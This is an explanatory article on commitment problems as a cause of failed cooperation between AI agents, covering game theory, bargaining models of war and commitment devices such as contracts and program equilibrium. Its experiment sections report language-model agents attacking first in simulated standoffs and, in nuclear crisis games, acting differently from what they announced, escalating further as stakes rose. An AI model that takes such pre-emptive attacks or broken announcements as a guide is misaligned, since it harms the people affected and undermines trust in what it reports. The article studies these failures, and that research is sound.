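# Commitment problems as a cause of failed cooperation between AI agents

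## What a commitment problem is

A commitment problem arises when agents would all gain from a deal, but at least one of them would have reason to break it later and nothing can hold that agent to it. The others expect this and stay out of the deal, so everyone ends up worse off than if the deal had been made and kept. The idea comes from economics and political science, where scholars have used it to explain failed trades, civil wars and wars between states. It also applies to AI agents, which are software systems that choose actions on behalf of a person or company and increasingly have to deal with one another.

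*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a survey that proposed cooperation as a distinct field of AI research, gives the example of two self-driving cars in heavy traffic. Car A needs to cross several lanes. Car B would let it in, but only if A keeps moving and does not settle in front of B. Once A is in the lane, B cannot make it move on, so B keeps the gap closed unless A can make a believable promise beforehand.

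The survey covers four capabilities that agents need to cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding means predicting what others want and will do, communication means sharing information with them, and institutions are the rules and norms that structure how agents deal with each other. Understanding and communication deal with failures caused by wrong or missing information. Commitment needs separate treatment because cooperation can fail even when nobody lacks information.

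### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard demonstration is a game between two players, Row and Column. Each chooses once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Either way, Row gets one more point by defecting, and the same is true for Column. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

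Understanding Column better would not lead Row to cooperate. Suppose Row thinks Column will cooperate with probability *q*. Cooperating then earns Row 2*q* on average, and defecting earns 3*q* + (1 − *q*), which is 1 + 2*q*. Defecting earns 1 more whatever *q* is, so Row would defect even if it could predict Column's choice perfectly.

It doesn't help for Column to announce that it will cooperate. The announcement is cheap talk, a message that neither binds Column nor changes the payoffs. Row has little reason to believe it, since Column gains by defecting whatever Row does. Even if Row did believe it, that would only raise *q*.

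In the Stag Hunt, another game that Dafoe and colleagues discuss, two hunters get 1 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes after hare gets 0 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets −1.2. Hunting the stag is therefore better if the hunter thinks the other is more than about 55% likely to join. A message can raise a hunter's estimate above that threshold, and a sender who expects to be believed does best by doing what it announced. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such threshold, because defecting is better whatever the other player does.

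The argument that talk changes nothing holds for a single round between agents who care only about the payoffs in the table. When the game is repeated, a player who defects today may lose the partner's cooperation tomorrow, so mutual cooperation can become a stable outcome, and a message can help players settle on it much as it does in the Stag Hunt. People may also feel bound by their word, which adds a payoff that the table leaves out. These two effects may explain why one exchange of messages before play raised cooperation from 49% to 84% in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an AI. Players almost always kept promises to cooperate, but they carried out threats to punish only about half the time.

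Such agents need a credible commitment, which is a promise or threat that others believe the agent will carry out because breaking it is impossible or would leave the agent worse off than keeping it. But credibility alone is not enough to secure cooperation. If Row binds itself to cooperate no matter what Column does, Column gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so it defects. Row then gets 0, which is worse than the 1 it would have had with no commitment.

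Suppose instead that Row makes a conditional commitment, binding itself to cooperate if and only if Column does. Column then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates out of self-interest, and Row gets 2 as well. Column doesn't have to promise anything, but Row needs a way to make its action depend on Column's, such as moving second or handing its move to a device that responds to Column's choice.

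The rule produces cooperation only because it is binding. Suppose Row moves second and merely announces the same rule. If Column cooperates, Row chooses between 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating, and defects. Column foresees this and defects from the start. Row would answer defection with defection anyway, since 1 beats 0, so only the promise to answer cooperation with cooperation needs support. Keeping that promise leaves Row one point worse off than breaking it, so any penalty above one point for breaking it would make it credible. Car A is in the same position once it has reached B's lane.

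### Information problems and commitment problems

The distinction that Dafoe and colleagues draw goes back to the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the cost. One answer is private information, meaning facts about a state's strength or aims that the other side cannot observe and the state may misstate. A state that might be bluffing about its army cannot easily prove that it isn't. The other answer is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them "would have an incentive to renege on the terms".

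A rough way to tell a commitment problem from an information problem is to ask whether the parties would cooperate if they all knew everything relevant. An investor and an entrepreneur may each have part of the evidence on whether a new business would be profitable, and each may hold back for fear that it won't be. If they could credibly pool what they know, a sound venture would go ahead, so they have an information problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players already know everything about the game and still fail to cooperate, so they have a commitment problem.

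Fearon concluded that essentially only these two mechanisms can explain war between rational states. Dafoe and colleagues report, with some caveats, that prominent scholars have made a more general claim that when rational agents fail to cooperate, there must be an information problem or a commitment problem.

Commitment problems and information problems often occur together, and solving one can remove the need to solve the other. A buyer who cannot judge the quality of a used machine has an information problem. If the seller makes a binding promise to refund the price if it is faulty, the sale can go ahead even though the buyer has learned nothing directly about the machine. Commitments can also depend on information. A conditional commitment influences another agent only if that agent knows about it, so an agent that has bound itself still has to prove that it has.

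The other caveat is that some scholars list indivisible goods as a third cause of conflict. If two parties want the same throne, there may be no split that both prefer to a fight. Fearon allowed for this in principle but found the explanation less compelling, because parties can usually add side payments, take turns or link the dispute to other issues.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose a fight would give the good to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4, and would destroy a fifth of its value. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. A lottery with the same odds and no destruction is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both should prefer it. But whoever loses the draw can ignore the result and fight anyway. Powell compares this to arbitration, which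 is of little use if the losing party can still go to court. The argument looks sound, but it sets aside information problems by assuming that both sides agree on the odds.

It is less settled whether information problems and commitment problems explain every failure. Powell notes Fearon's suggestion that coordination might be a third cause. A game can have several stable outcomes, some of them involving a costly fight, and the players may land in a bad one. Powell considers this a weak explanation unless someone can also say why the players would end up there. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the possibility more weight in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* It treats miscoordination and preferences that dispose an agent to conflict as separate causes, and holds that credible commitment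 and the disclosure of information cannot by themselves remove either one. So the claim that every failure needs an information problem or a commitment problem is probably best read as covering rational agents that want to avoid the costs of conflict and can reach a good outcome when one is available, and people who build AI agents cannot assume that their agents meet these conditions.

### Kinds of commitment

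A commitment device is anything that makes a commitment credible. Dafoe and colleagues call a device "soft" if it changes an agent's incentives, as a penalty for non-compliance does, and "hard" if it removes some of the agent's options. The standard example of a hard device is an invading force that burns its boats so that it cannot retreat. A soft device can fail when the payoffs change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a penalty of 1.5 is enough to make Row keep its promise. If the reward for one-sided defection rose from 3 to 5, Row would get 3.5 for defecting, even after the penalty, and 2 for keeping its promise, so it would defect. A hard device that removed Row's option to defect would still work.

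Commitment devices also differ in who has to agree to them. An agent can set up a unilateral device alone, but a multilateral device, such as a legal contract, takes effect only when several parties consent.

The last distinction is between unconditional and conditional commitments. An unconditional commitment fixes an action whatever others do, and the most common way to make one is to take a step that is hard to reverse. A large firm does this when it adopts a technical standard, and smaller firms then adjust. An unconditional commitment works when the others' best reply is the one the committed party wants. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and if one visibly cannot swerve, the other's best option is to swerve. An unconditional commitment to cooperate fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the other player's best reply is to defect.

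Conditional commitments can support more exact promises, but Dafoe and colleagues think they are typically much harder for one agent to build alone, probably because the agent must commit to a more complicated pattern of behavior. They suspect that most conditional commitment devices in human society are multilateral for this reason. Software might make it somewhat easier for one agent to build them alone, since an if-then rule is easy to write into a program. The hard part is showing others that the program will really run it. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to instructions that others can audit.

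Several unilateral conditional commitments can together have the same effect as a joint one. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. In the United States, state electors choose the president, and most states give all their electors to the candidate who wins the state. A state that joins the compact pledges its electors to the winner of the national popular vote instead. The *Agreement Among the States to Elect the President by National Popular Vote* (Vermont Statutes Online) says that the pledge takes effect only once states with a majority of the electoral votes have enacted the compact. No state has to go first and give up its influence for nothing, which is what happened to Row when it promised to cooperate unconditionally.

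Virginia joined in April 2026, bringing the members' total to 222 of the required 270 electoral votes (Lopez, 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort*). The campaign group National Popular Vote (2026) sees a way to gain the remaining 48 in 2027, because the November 2026 elections gave Democrats full control of five more states, which together have 61 votes.

The compact also restricts reneging. A member may withdraw, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a presidential term has no effect until a new president or vice president has qualified for office. This covers the weeks after the election, when a state whose voters backed the national loser would be most tempted to withdraw. It is uncertain whether the rule would hold, since Lopez reports that lawsuits are likely if the compact reaches 270. The compact is also an imperfect example of unilateral commitment because, although each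 state passes its own law, the text of that law describes an agreement among members.

### What the paper asked of AI researchers

Dafoe and colleagues wanted researchers to develop languages for specifying commitments, with a precise meaning for the actions that agents take under them. *GenCoord* (2026) gives agents built on large language models a small formal language of this kind. One line lists the tasks that an agent takes on, and another lists the tasks that it requests from a named partner. Each list has at most five tasks, such as obtaining a resource or building a component. Different spellings of the same task are converted to one standard form so that they don't change the commitment.

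A precise language makes clear what an agent has promised, but the agent may still have reason to break the promise. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) is about commitments that AI agents cannot break. It draws on research into proof assistants, which are programs that check formal proofs.

The survey also called for algorithms that work out which commitment an agent should make, and for better predictions of how others will respond to it. A small game shows that the best commitment is not always obvious.

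| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Without commitment, Row plays top, because top is better for Row whatever Column does. Column therefore plays left, and Row gets 2. If Row can bind itself to bottom, Column switches to right and Row gets 3. Row can do even better by binding itself to a coin toss between top and bottom, weighted very slightly toward bottom. Right remains Column's best reply, and Row's average payoff rises to almost 3.5, but Column's falls from 1 to about 0.5. An algorithm that finds the best commitment for one agent can therefore leave the other worse off than it would be without commitment.

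Finally, Dafoe and colleagues proposed studying particular domains, such as disarmament. The aim is to find commitments that would make the parties better off if someone could add them to the existing situation.

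## How the inability to commit turns bargaining into conflict

Both sides lose something by fighting, whoever wins. If they agree on each side's chance of winning, they can divide the prize in proportion to those chances and keep what the fight would have wasted. Fearon's question about war therefore applies to any dispute in which the parties can resort to a fight that wastes resources. For AI agents, that fight might be a price war, a lawsuit between their owners or a cyberattack.

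### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a good worth 1, and the winner of a fight takes all of it. A wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs A *c*_A and B *c*_B. On average, A gets *p* − *c*_A from a fight and B gets 1 − *p* − *c*_B.

Now suppose they settle peacefully, with A getting a share *x* and B getting the rest. A prefers this to fighting if *x* is above *p* − *c*_A, and B prefers it if *x* is below *p* + *c*_B. The divisions between these two points make up the bargaining range. If *p* is 0.5 and each side's cost is 0.1, both sides prefer any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to fighting.

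Greater strength shifts the range without narrowing it, because the width is always the sum of the two costs. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would run from 0.8 to 1, and B would still rather accept a small share than fight for more.

Fearon assumes that the good is divisible and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. The sides must also agree on the odds. If each were certain of winning, each would demand at least 0.9, and no division would satisfy both. That would be an information problem. In a commitment problem, both sides know the range but cannot rely on any division within it.

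### First-strike advantages

Fearon illustrates one way this can happen with two gunslingers in a place with no effective sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk death in a gunfight. But neither can make a believable promise not to shoot when the other turns around.

Let *p*_f be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and *p*_s A's chance if B does. A will hold back only if peace gives it at least *p*_f − *c*_A, and B will hold back only if peace gives it at least 1 − *p*_s − *c*_B. If *p*_f − *p*_s is greater than *c*_A + *c*_B, these two minimum shares add up to more than the whole good, and no peace can hold without outside enforcement.

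With *p*_f = 0.7, *p*_s = 0.3 and costs of 0.1, each side needs 0.6, so together they need 1.2, but there is only 1 to divide.

Both sides would still prefer an even split, which gives each of them 0.5, to a fight in which they strike at the same moment, which gives each 0.4 on average. But a side that strikes alone can expect 0.6 and leaves the other with 0.2. These payoffs are ordered as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so both strike.

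Repetition can sustain cooperation in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but not between the gunslingers, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. A strategy such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, therefore cannot deter a fatal first shot, however long the game might have lasted. The attacker does lose whatever it would have gained later from a living partner, so the argument holds only if winning outright is worth more than continued peace, which will not be true of every pair of agents.

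Fearon thinks that a first-strike advantage alone rarely causes war. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. More plausibly, a first-strike advantage makes other problems worse by narrowing the range of workable divisions. If *p*_f were 0.55 and *p*_s were 0.45, that range would run from 0.45 to 0.55, half its original width. A bluff or a good that is hard to split could then more easily prevent a settlement.

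If the advantage is only that attacking takes fewer resources than defending, it narrows the bargaining range but doesn't create this commitment problem.

### Shifting power

Agreements can also fail because one side is about to become stronger. In Fearon's model of this case, A and B divide the good again in every period, forever. Each time, A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or fights. The winner of a fight keeps the whole good from then on. A payoff one period away is worth δ times as much as the same payoff today, where δ is less than 1, so holding the whole good forever is worth 1/(1 − δ).

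A's chance of winning is *p*₁ in the first period and rises to *p*₂ in the second, where it stays. From then on A can demand *p*₂ + *c*_B(1 − δ) in every period, which leaves B just willing to accept. B sees this coming. The most that A can offer to keep B from fighting in the first period is the entire good for that one period, and this isn't enough if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*_B(1 − δ)².

With δ = 0.9, *p*₁ = 0.4, *p*₂ = 0.8 and a cost of 1 for each side, the good is worth 10 in total. If B fights at once, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it waits, A will take 0.9 of the good in every later period. B gets at most 1 in the first period and 0.1 in each period after that, so waiting is worth at most 1.9 to B. B therefore fights, and A can expect 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3.

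A permanent 40:60 split would have given 4 to A and 6 to B. Each would have been better off by exactly the cost of the fight, but nothing can hold A to a share of 0.4 once it can demand 0.9.

B attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. Neither side misjudges the other. Fearon points out that the failure also depends on B's own inability to commit. If B could bind itself to fight in the second period rather than accept worse terms, A would gain nothing from its new strength, and B would have no reason to fight in the first period.

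A may also have reason to give up some of its new strength. Suppose A could hold its chance of winning to 0.45 instead of letting it rise to 0.8. B could then get up to 5.05 by waiting, slightly more than the 5 it expects from fighting, so A could buy B off. A would end up with 5 instead of 3. This only works if A can limit its strength in a way that B can rely on, since B doesn't believe a promise not to use that strength. Fearon sees the same logic in the old diplomatic practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

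### Bargaining over sources of power

Sometimes the good in dispute is a source of strength. Two AI agents, A and B, might bargain over computing capacity that would make either one more capable. B might be willing to give up a tenth of the capacity if that ended the dispute, but the tenth would make A stronger, and A could then ask for more. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

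The inability to commit leads to conflict only under some conditions. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's in which the parties never fight as long as each small concession changes the odds only slightly. A keeps asking for more, and B keeps agreeing because each demand is just barely better for it than a fight. B may eventually give up a great deal without a fight.

Fighting occurs only if a concession would make A's chance of winning jump, as handing over a mountain pass might. Among AI agents, the equivalent might be a password that gives one agent control of the other's systems. In Powell's version of the model, where fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the good, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*). If a fight would destroy a fifth of the good, the concession would have to raise A's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points.

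### What the three cases share

Powell argues that large, rapid shifts of power cause the conflict in all three cases. A side that is weak now and will be strong later has to offer its rival enough to keep it from fighting in the meantime. The rising side can offer everything it has today, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less tomorrow than it could then get by fighting. If the most it can credibly offer is less than the rival can get by fighting now, the rival fights.

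This happens when the shift in power is larger than what a fight would waste. In the example above, A could secure 3 by fighting in the first period and 7 by fighting in the second. Since 7 in the next period is worth 6.3 now, the shift amounts to 3.3, while the fight would waste only 2.

A first-strike advantage creates this kind of shift because a side that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first. Conceding a strategic good creates such a shift directly.

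A shift in power that causes a fight when it happens all at once can pass peacefully when it is gradual. Suppose A's chance of winning still rose from 0.4 to 0.8, but by 0.05 in each of eight periods. A could then leave B with 95% of the good in the first period, 90% in the second and so on, and B would never do better by fighting.

Powell also describes a mechanism that can cause conflict without a shift in power. If two sides must spend heavily on defence forever to keep the peace, one of them may prefer a single costly attempt to remove the threat. The usual bargaining model leaves this out because it assumes that keeping the peace requires no spending. Two companies whose agents constantly probe each other's systems could be in this position.

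### When AI agents would face these problems

AI agents could face rapid shifts in power more often than states do. A state may need years to build an army, but an agent's abilities can jump when its developer installs a new model or runs many more copies of the agent. An agent that expects an upgrade has reason to delay a settlement, and its rival has reason to force one before the upgrade happens. Attacks on computer systems may also favor whoever moves first, particularly if the attacker can lock the other side out.

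Other features of AI agents make the theory less applicable to them. A company can restore an agent from a backup, so the victim of an attack may still be able to retaliate. Most agents also act for people or firms that can go to court, so they have something like the sheriff the gunslingers lacked. The theory fits best where an attack would do lasting damage and no court or owner could step in quickly.

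An agent's ordinary record may be a poor guide to what it would do when the stakes are high. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of dangers that arise when AI systems interact, argues, citing Fearon and Powell, that high stakes may put agents under extreme pressure to defect. This makes trust harder to establish, even if developers can give assurances about most agents' day-to-day performance.

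### An experiment with the gunslingers' choice

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested language-model agents, which are AI systems that use large language models to choose actions as well as produce text. In every period, each agent chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The instructions ranked the outcomes in the gunslingers' order, from best to worst: attacking a passive opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

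The basic version had two agents, who did not know how many periods there would be. In other versions, there was a third agent, the agents knew there would be exactly ten periods, or they could send non-binding public messages. Each of four models played each version 20 times, for 320 games in all. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in an attack.

| Model | Basic version | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
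|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| **All models** | **65** | **81.3** | **100** | **42.5** |

The figure is higher with a third agent partly because one more agent could attack, but individual agents were also more likely to attack. In the basic version, 79 of 160 agents (49%) attacked, compared with 149 of 240 (62%) in the three-agent version.

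A known end removes the reason for restraint, starting with the last period. In the tenth period there is no future peace to protect, so both agents attack. That leaves nothing to protect in the ninth period either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Three-quarters of the games with a known end were over in the first period.

### Why messages that bind nobody reduced attacks

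If attacking is always better, as in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, non-binding messages should make no difference. Chupilkin suggests that messages helped because agents used them to signal restraint and build trust. Some agents proposed rules, such as announcing any attack one round in advance.

The timing of the attacks makes this unlikely to be the main explanation. In the design Chupilkin describes, agents could read a message only in periods after it was sent, so none had read any messages when they chose in the first period. Yet the whole decline came in that period, when attacks fell from 51 in the basic version to 33 in the version with messages. Each version had just one later attack.

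Knowing that there would be a chance to talk may have been enough. The instructions did not make clear whether the rewards of peace would add up across periods. If they do, an agent that attacks a peaceful partner gives up the rewards of any later peaceful periods, so holding back can be the better choice as long as the other agent holds back too. The game then resembles the Stag Hunt, and a little more confidence in the partner can be enough for an agent to hold back. Fearon thought communication would easily solve a first-strike problem of that form.

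The agents' written reasoning suggests that they read the game in both ways. Claude Sonnet weighed a long run of second-best outcomes against a single best one and chose peace. GPT-5 argued in some games that attacking ruled out the worst outcome. Messages hardly changed its behavior, as it attacked in 18 games with them and 19 without.

Alternatively, instructions that mention public messages may lead a model to produce the kind of cooperative behavior that goes with diplomacy in its training text. The experiment cannot distinguish this from a real change in what agents expected of each other.

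### Nuclear crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and each could later compare the other's announcements with its actions.

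GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's reliability depended on the stakes. It matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but went further than announced in 70% of cases at the middle levels and 60% at the highest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives reason to expect this pattern, in which an agent looks reliable until the stakes are high.

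The size of the contrast is less certain. For the overall match rate, Payne counted an action as matching the announcement if the two were within 50 points on a numerical scale that the models did not see. On that scale, a formal protest and a border incursion are 47 points apart, while neighboring nuclear options are often 100 or more apart. If the breakdown by level used the same rule, matches were much easier to achieve at the lower levels.

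In every game that cast one state as a rising power and the other as a declining one, Payne found models reasoning that they should act before the balance shifted or an opportunity passed. This sounds like Fearon's account of shifting power, but that reading has two problems.

The instructions supplied much of the reasoning. They told the declining state that appearing weak would speed its decline, and told the rising state that this was its moment to challenge the established order. Combat wore down both sides' forces, but no rule that Payne sets out made the rising state stronger over time.

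The rising states were also eager to escalate. In Fearon's model, a rising state should want to delay, since it can get better terms later without a fight. Payne's results fit a commitment problem less well than they fit power transition theory, in which rising states take risks.

Deadlines had a clearer effect. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. As in Chupilkin's experiment, agents showed less restraint when they knew there would be no later period. But Payne's games with deadlines also had different stories and higher stakes, so time pressure may not be the whole cause.

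### Incentives or learned habits

Chupilkin's ranking of outcomes puts the agents in a situation with a commitment problem, at least if the ranking covers the game as a whole. This does not show that they attacked because of it. They might have worked out their incentives, or they might have repeated what people have written about games and wars.

The best evidence that incentives cause the attacks is that all four of Chupilkin's models attacked more often when there was a third agent, and attacked in every game with a known end. But the models' written reasoning in those games uses terms like "backward induction" and "subgame-perfect," which they probably learned from the literature that predicts this result. Under the same incentives, attacks occurred in 95% of GPT-5's basic games and none of Claude Sonnet's, so something other than the payoffs strongly affects whether a model attacks.

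Payne's games are stronger evidence of habit. Eight of the 30 options were concessions of some kind, but no model chose one in 329 turns, even when losing badly. The rules encouraged this by awarding territory to whichever side escalated further, and the models had no way to propose a division and have it take effect. The games therefore provide little evidence about why a deal within the bargaining range would fail.

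In reply to the worry about priming, Payne points out that the three models behaved very differently under the same instructions. This shows that the instructions did not determine the outcome, but it doesn't establish that incentives did, because the models could also have picked up different habits from their different training.

Numerical payoffs would allow a better test. An experimenter could raise the first-strike advantage from just below the combined losses from fighting to just above them, and describe the same game as a war in some runs and a business dispute in others. Agents that respond to the commitment problem should start attacking at about the same first-strike advantage under both descriptions.

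## What can make an AI agent's promise credible

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets an extra point for breaking a promise to cooperate. A commitment device has to cancel that point or make it impossible to get. Repeated dealings, mediators, contracts and readable code can all do this, but each depends on something that AI agents often lack, such as a lasting identity or someone to enforce the terms.

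### Repetition and reputation

Suppose Row and Column play repeatedly, with a probability *w* of another round after each one. Both follow a strategy called the grim trigger, cooperating until somebody defects and defecting from then on. If Row defects in one round, it gets 3 instead of 2 in that round, but 1 instead of 2 in every later round. There are *w*/(1 − *w*) later rounds on average, so the average loss is at least as large as the gain if *w* is at least one half. With *w* = 0.8, Row would lose 4 points on average to gain 1.

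In a repeated game, punishing defection with defection needs no outside enforcement, since defecting is the best reply to defection. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) still considers repetition an incomplete solution. Some games happen only once. In repeated games, permanent defection is also stable, so players have to work out which outcome to expect. Cooperation can also be fragile. In one model of players on a social network, the largest group that could sustain cooperation dropped suddenly from everyone to no one as conditions gradually changed.

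If agents keep changing partners, reputation can replace a shared history. Each agent starts in good standing and loses it if it defects against a partner in good standing. Other agents then defect against the offender. To apply this rule, an agent also has to know about its partner's earlier partners, because defecting to punish an offender should not count as an offense.

Reputation deters defection only if an agent's bad record stays with it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can start and end AI agents at will, so agents may not have the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity needs. If an agent's owner is about to delete it, defecting can't hurt it in later rounds. An owner can also give a defector a new name. If other agents trust newcomers, the renamed defector can collect 3 in every round while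 honest agents get 2. Other agents could distrust all newcomers, but that would also hurt the honest ones.

A thousand copies of an agent might share one good record, but if their owner gave some of them new instructions, the record would be weak evidence of what those copies would do. Attaching the record to the owner would probably help, since a company is harder to replace than an agent. The other side would then need proof of who owns the agent it is dealing with.

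### Mediators

A mediator can make cooperation stable in a single round. Each player may let the mediator choose its move, and both know the mediator's rule in advance. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but if only one delegates, the mediator defects for that player. The table shows Row's payoffs.

| | Column delegates | Column cooperates itself | Column defects itself |
|---|---|---|---|
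| **Row delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Row cooperates itself** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Row defects itself** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for Row than acting for itself, and it is strictly better if Column delegates too. Row doesn't have to trust Column, but both have to trust the mediator to follow its rule. The mediator also needs control over the moves, because if Row could take back control of its move after both had delegated, it would defect and get a payoff of 3.

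### Contracts

A contract changes what the players earn but lets them choose their own moves. Suppose Row and Column agree that a lone defector pays the cooperator 2. The defector is left with 3 − 2 = 1, and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. Mutual cooperation still gives each player 2, and mutual defection gives each 1. So each player earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

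As with a penalty for breaking a promise, any amount above 1 is enough. Unlike a fine paid to somebody else, the contract also removes the danger of cooperating alone, because the money goes to the cooperator.

Both players have to accept the contract. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used the same payoffs in an experiment, cites an earlier proof that payments that each player promises unilaterally do not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A contract also needs someone or something that can tell who defected and collect the money. For agents that trade online, this could be a program that holds a deposit from each side.

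### Programs that read each other's code

Software allows a kind of commitment that people can hardly make. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

If Row and Column both submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2. If Column submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so Row's program defects and Column gets at most 1. The same reasoning applies to Row, so neither player has a reason to switch. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, a set of programs from which no player gains by switching alone.

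Each program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. Row's program only has to compare two files, not run Column's program, so neither program waits for the other's output.

Tennenholtz also proved that any outcome can arise in some program equilibrium if it gives each player at least its minimum, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this minimum is 1. The programs play the agreed moves if all their texts match, and otherwise hold the player that deviated to its minimum. Similar results exist for repeated games, but program equilibrium needs only one round. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

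Exact matching is brittle, because one extra space in Column's program makes Row's program defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds run by AI systems. Each system might need code for its own fund's causes, so the programs would differ even if both funds wanted to cooperate.

A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the result. If both programs did only this, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that sometimes cooperates without running a simulation and otherwise does what the opponent does against it. When two copies meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without starting another, and every layer above it copies that choice. If the program skips the simulation 1% of the time, an opponent that always defects gets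 3 in 1% of cases and 1 in the rest, or 1.02 on average, well below the 2 it would get by cooperating.

Programs of this kind respond to another program's behavior, so extra spaces and different variable names no longer matter. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer write in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such programs treat two programs the same way if those two behave the same.

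Other programs analyze the opponent's code without running it. One of them searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Nobody can exploit this program as long as its proof system proves only true statements. Two copies of the program will cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act. They can find the proofs they need because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself.

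Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, put this theory into a form that a computer can check. They also studied programs with only partial information about each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, giving programs more of this information increased both the amount of cooperation that could be stable and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population.

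Today's AI agents are hard to read in this way. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, note that a neural network's behavior depends on millions of numbers that another agent can't interpret. They had language models write each agent's strategy as ordinary code and read the other agents' code, an approach that *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had introduced slightly earlier. This makes the strategy readable, but it constrains the agent only if the agent lets the code choose its move.

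Secure hardware can certify which program a machine is running, and a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, can show that a program has some property without revealing the program. Neither guarantees that the program's output controls what the agent does. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems gives the example of two robots that each choose a move by pressing a button. Each robot can read the other's code and still not know whether the other will press the button its code selects.

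### How well language models use these devices

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and a small Qwen model. They told each model to maximize its own points and gave the moves neutral labels, so that the models would be less likely to recognize the games. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models played three other games:

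- In the Public Goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a shared pot.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other.
- In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides whether to share the returns.

In the repeated games, the chance of another round was 0.8. To choose a mediator or contract, each agent proposed one and the agents then voted. The table gives average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

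| Device | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
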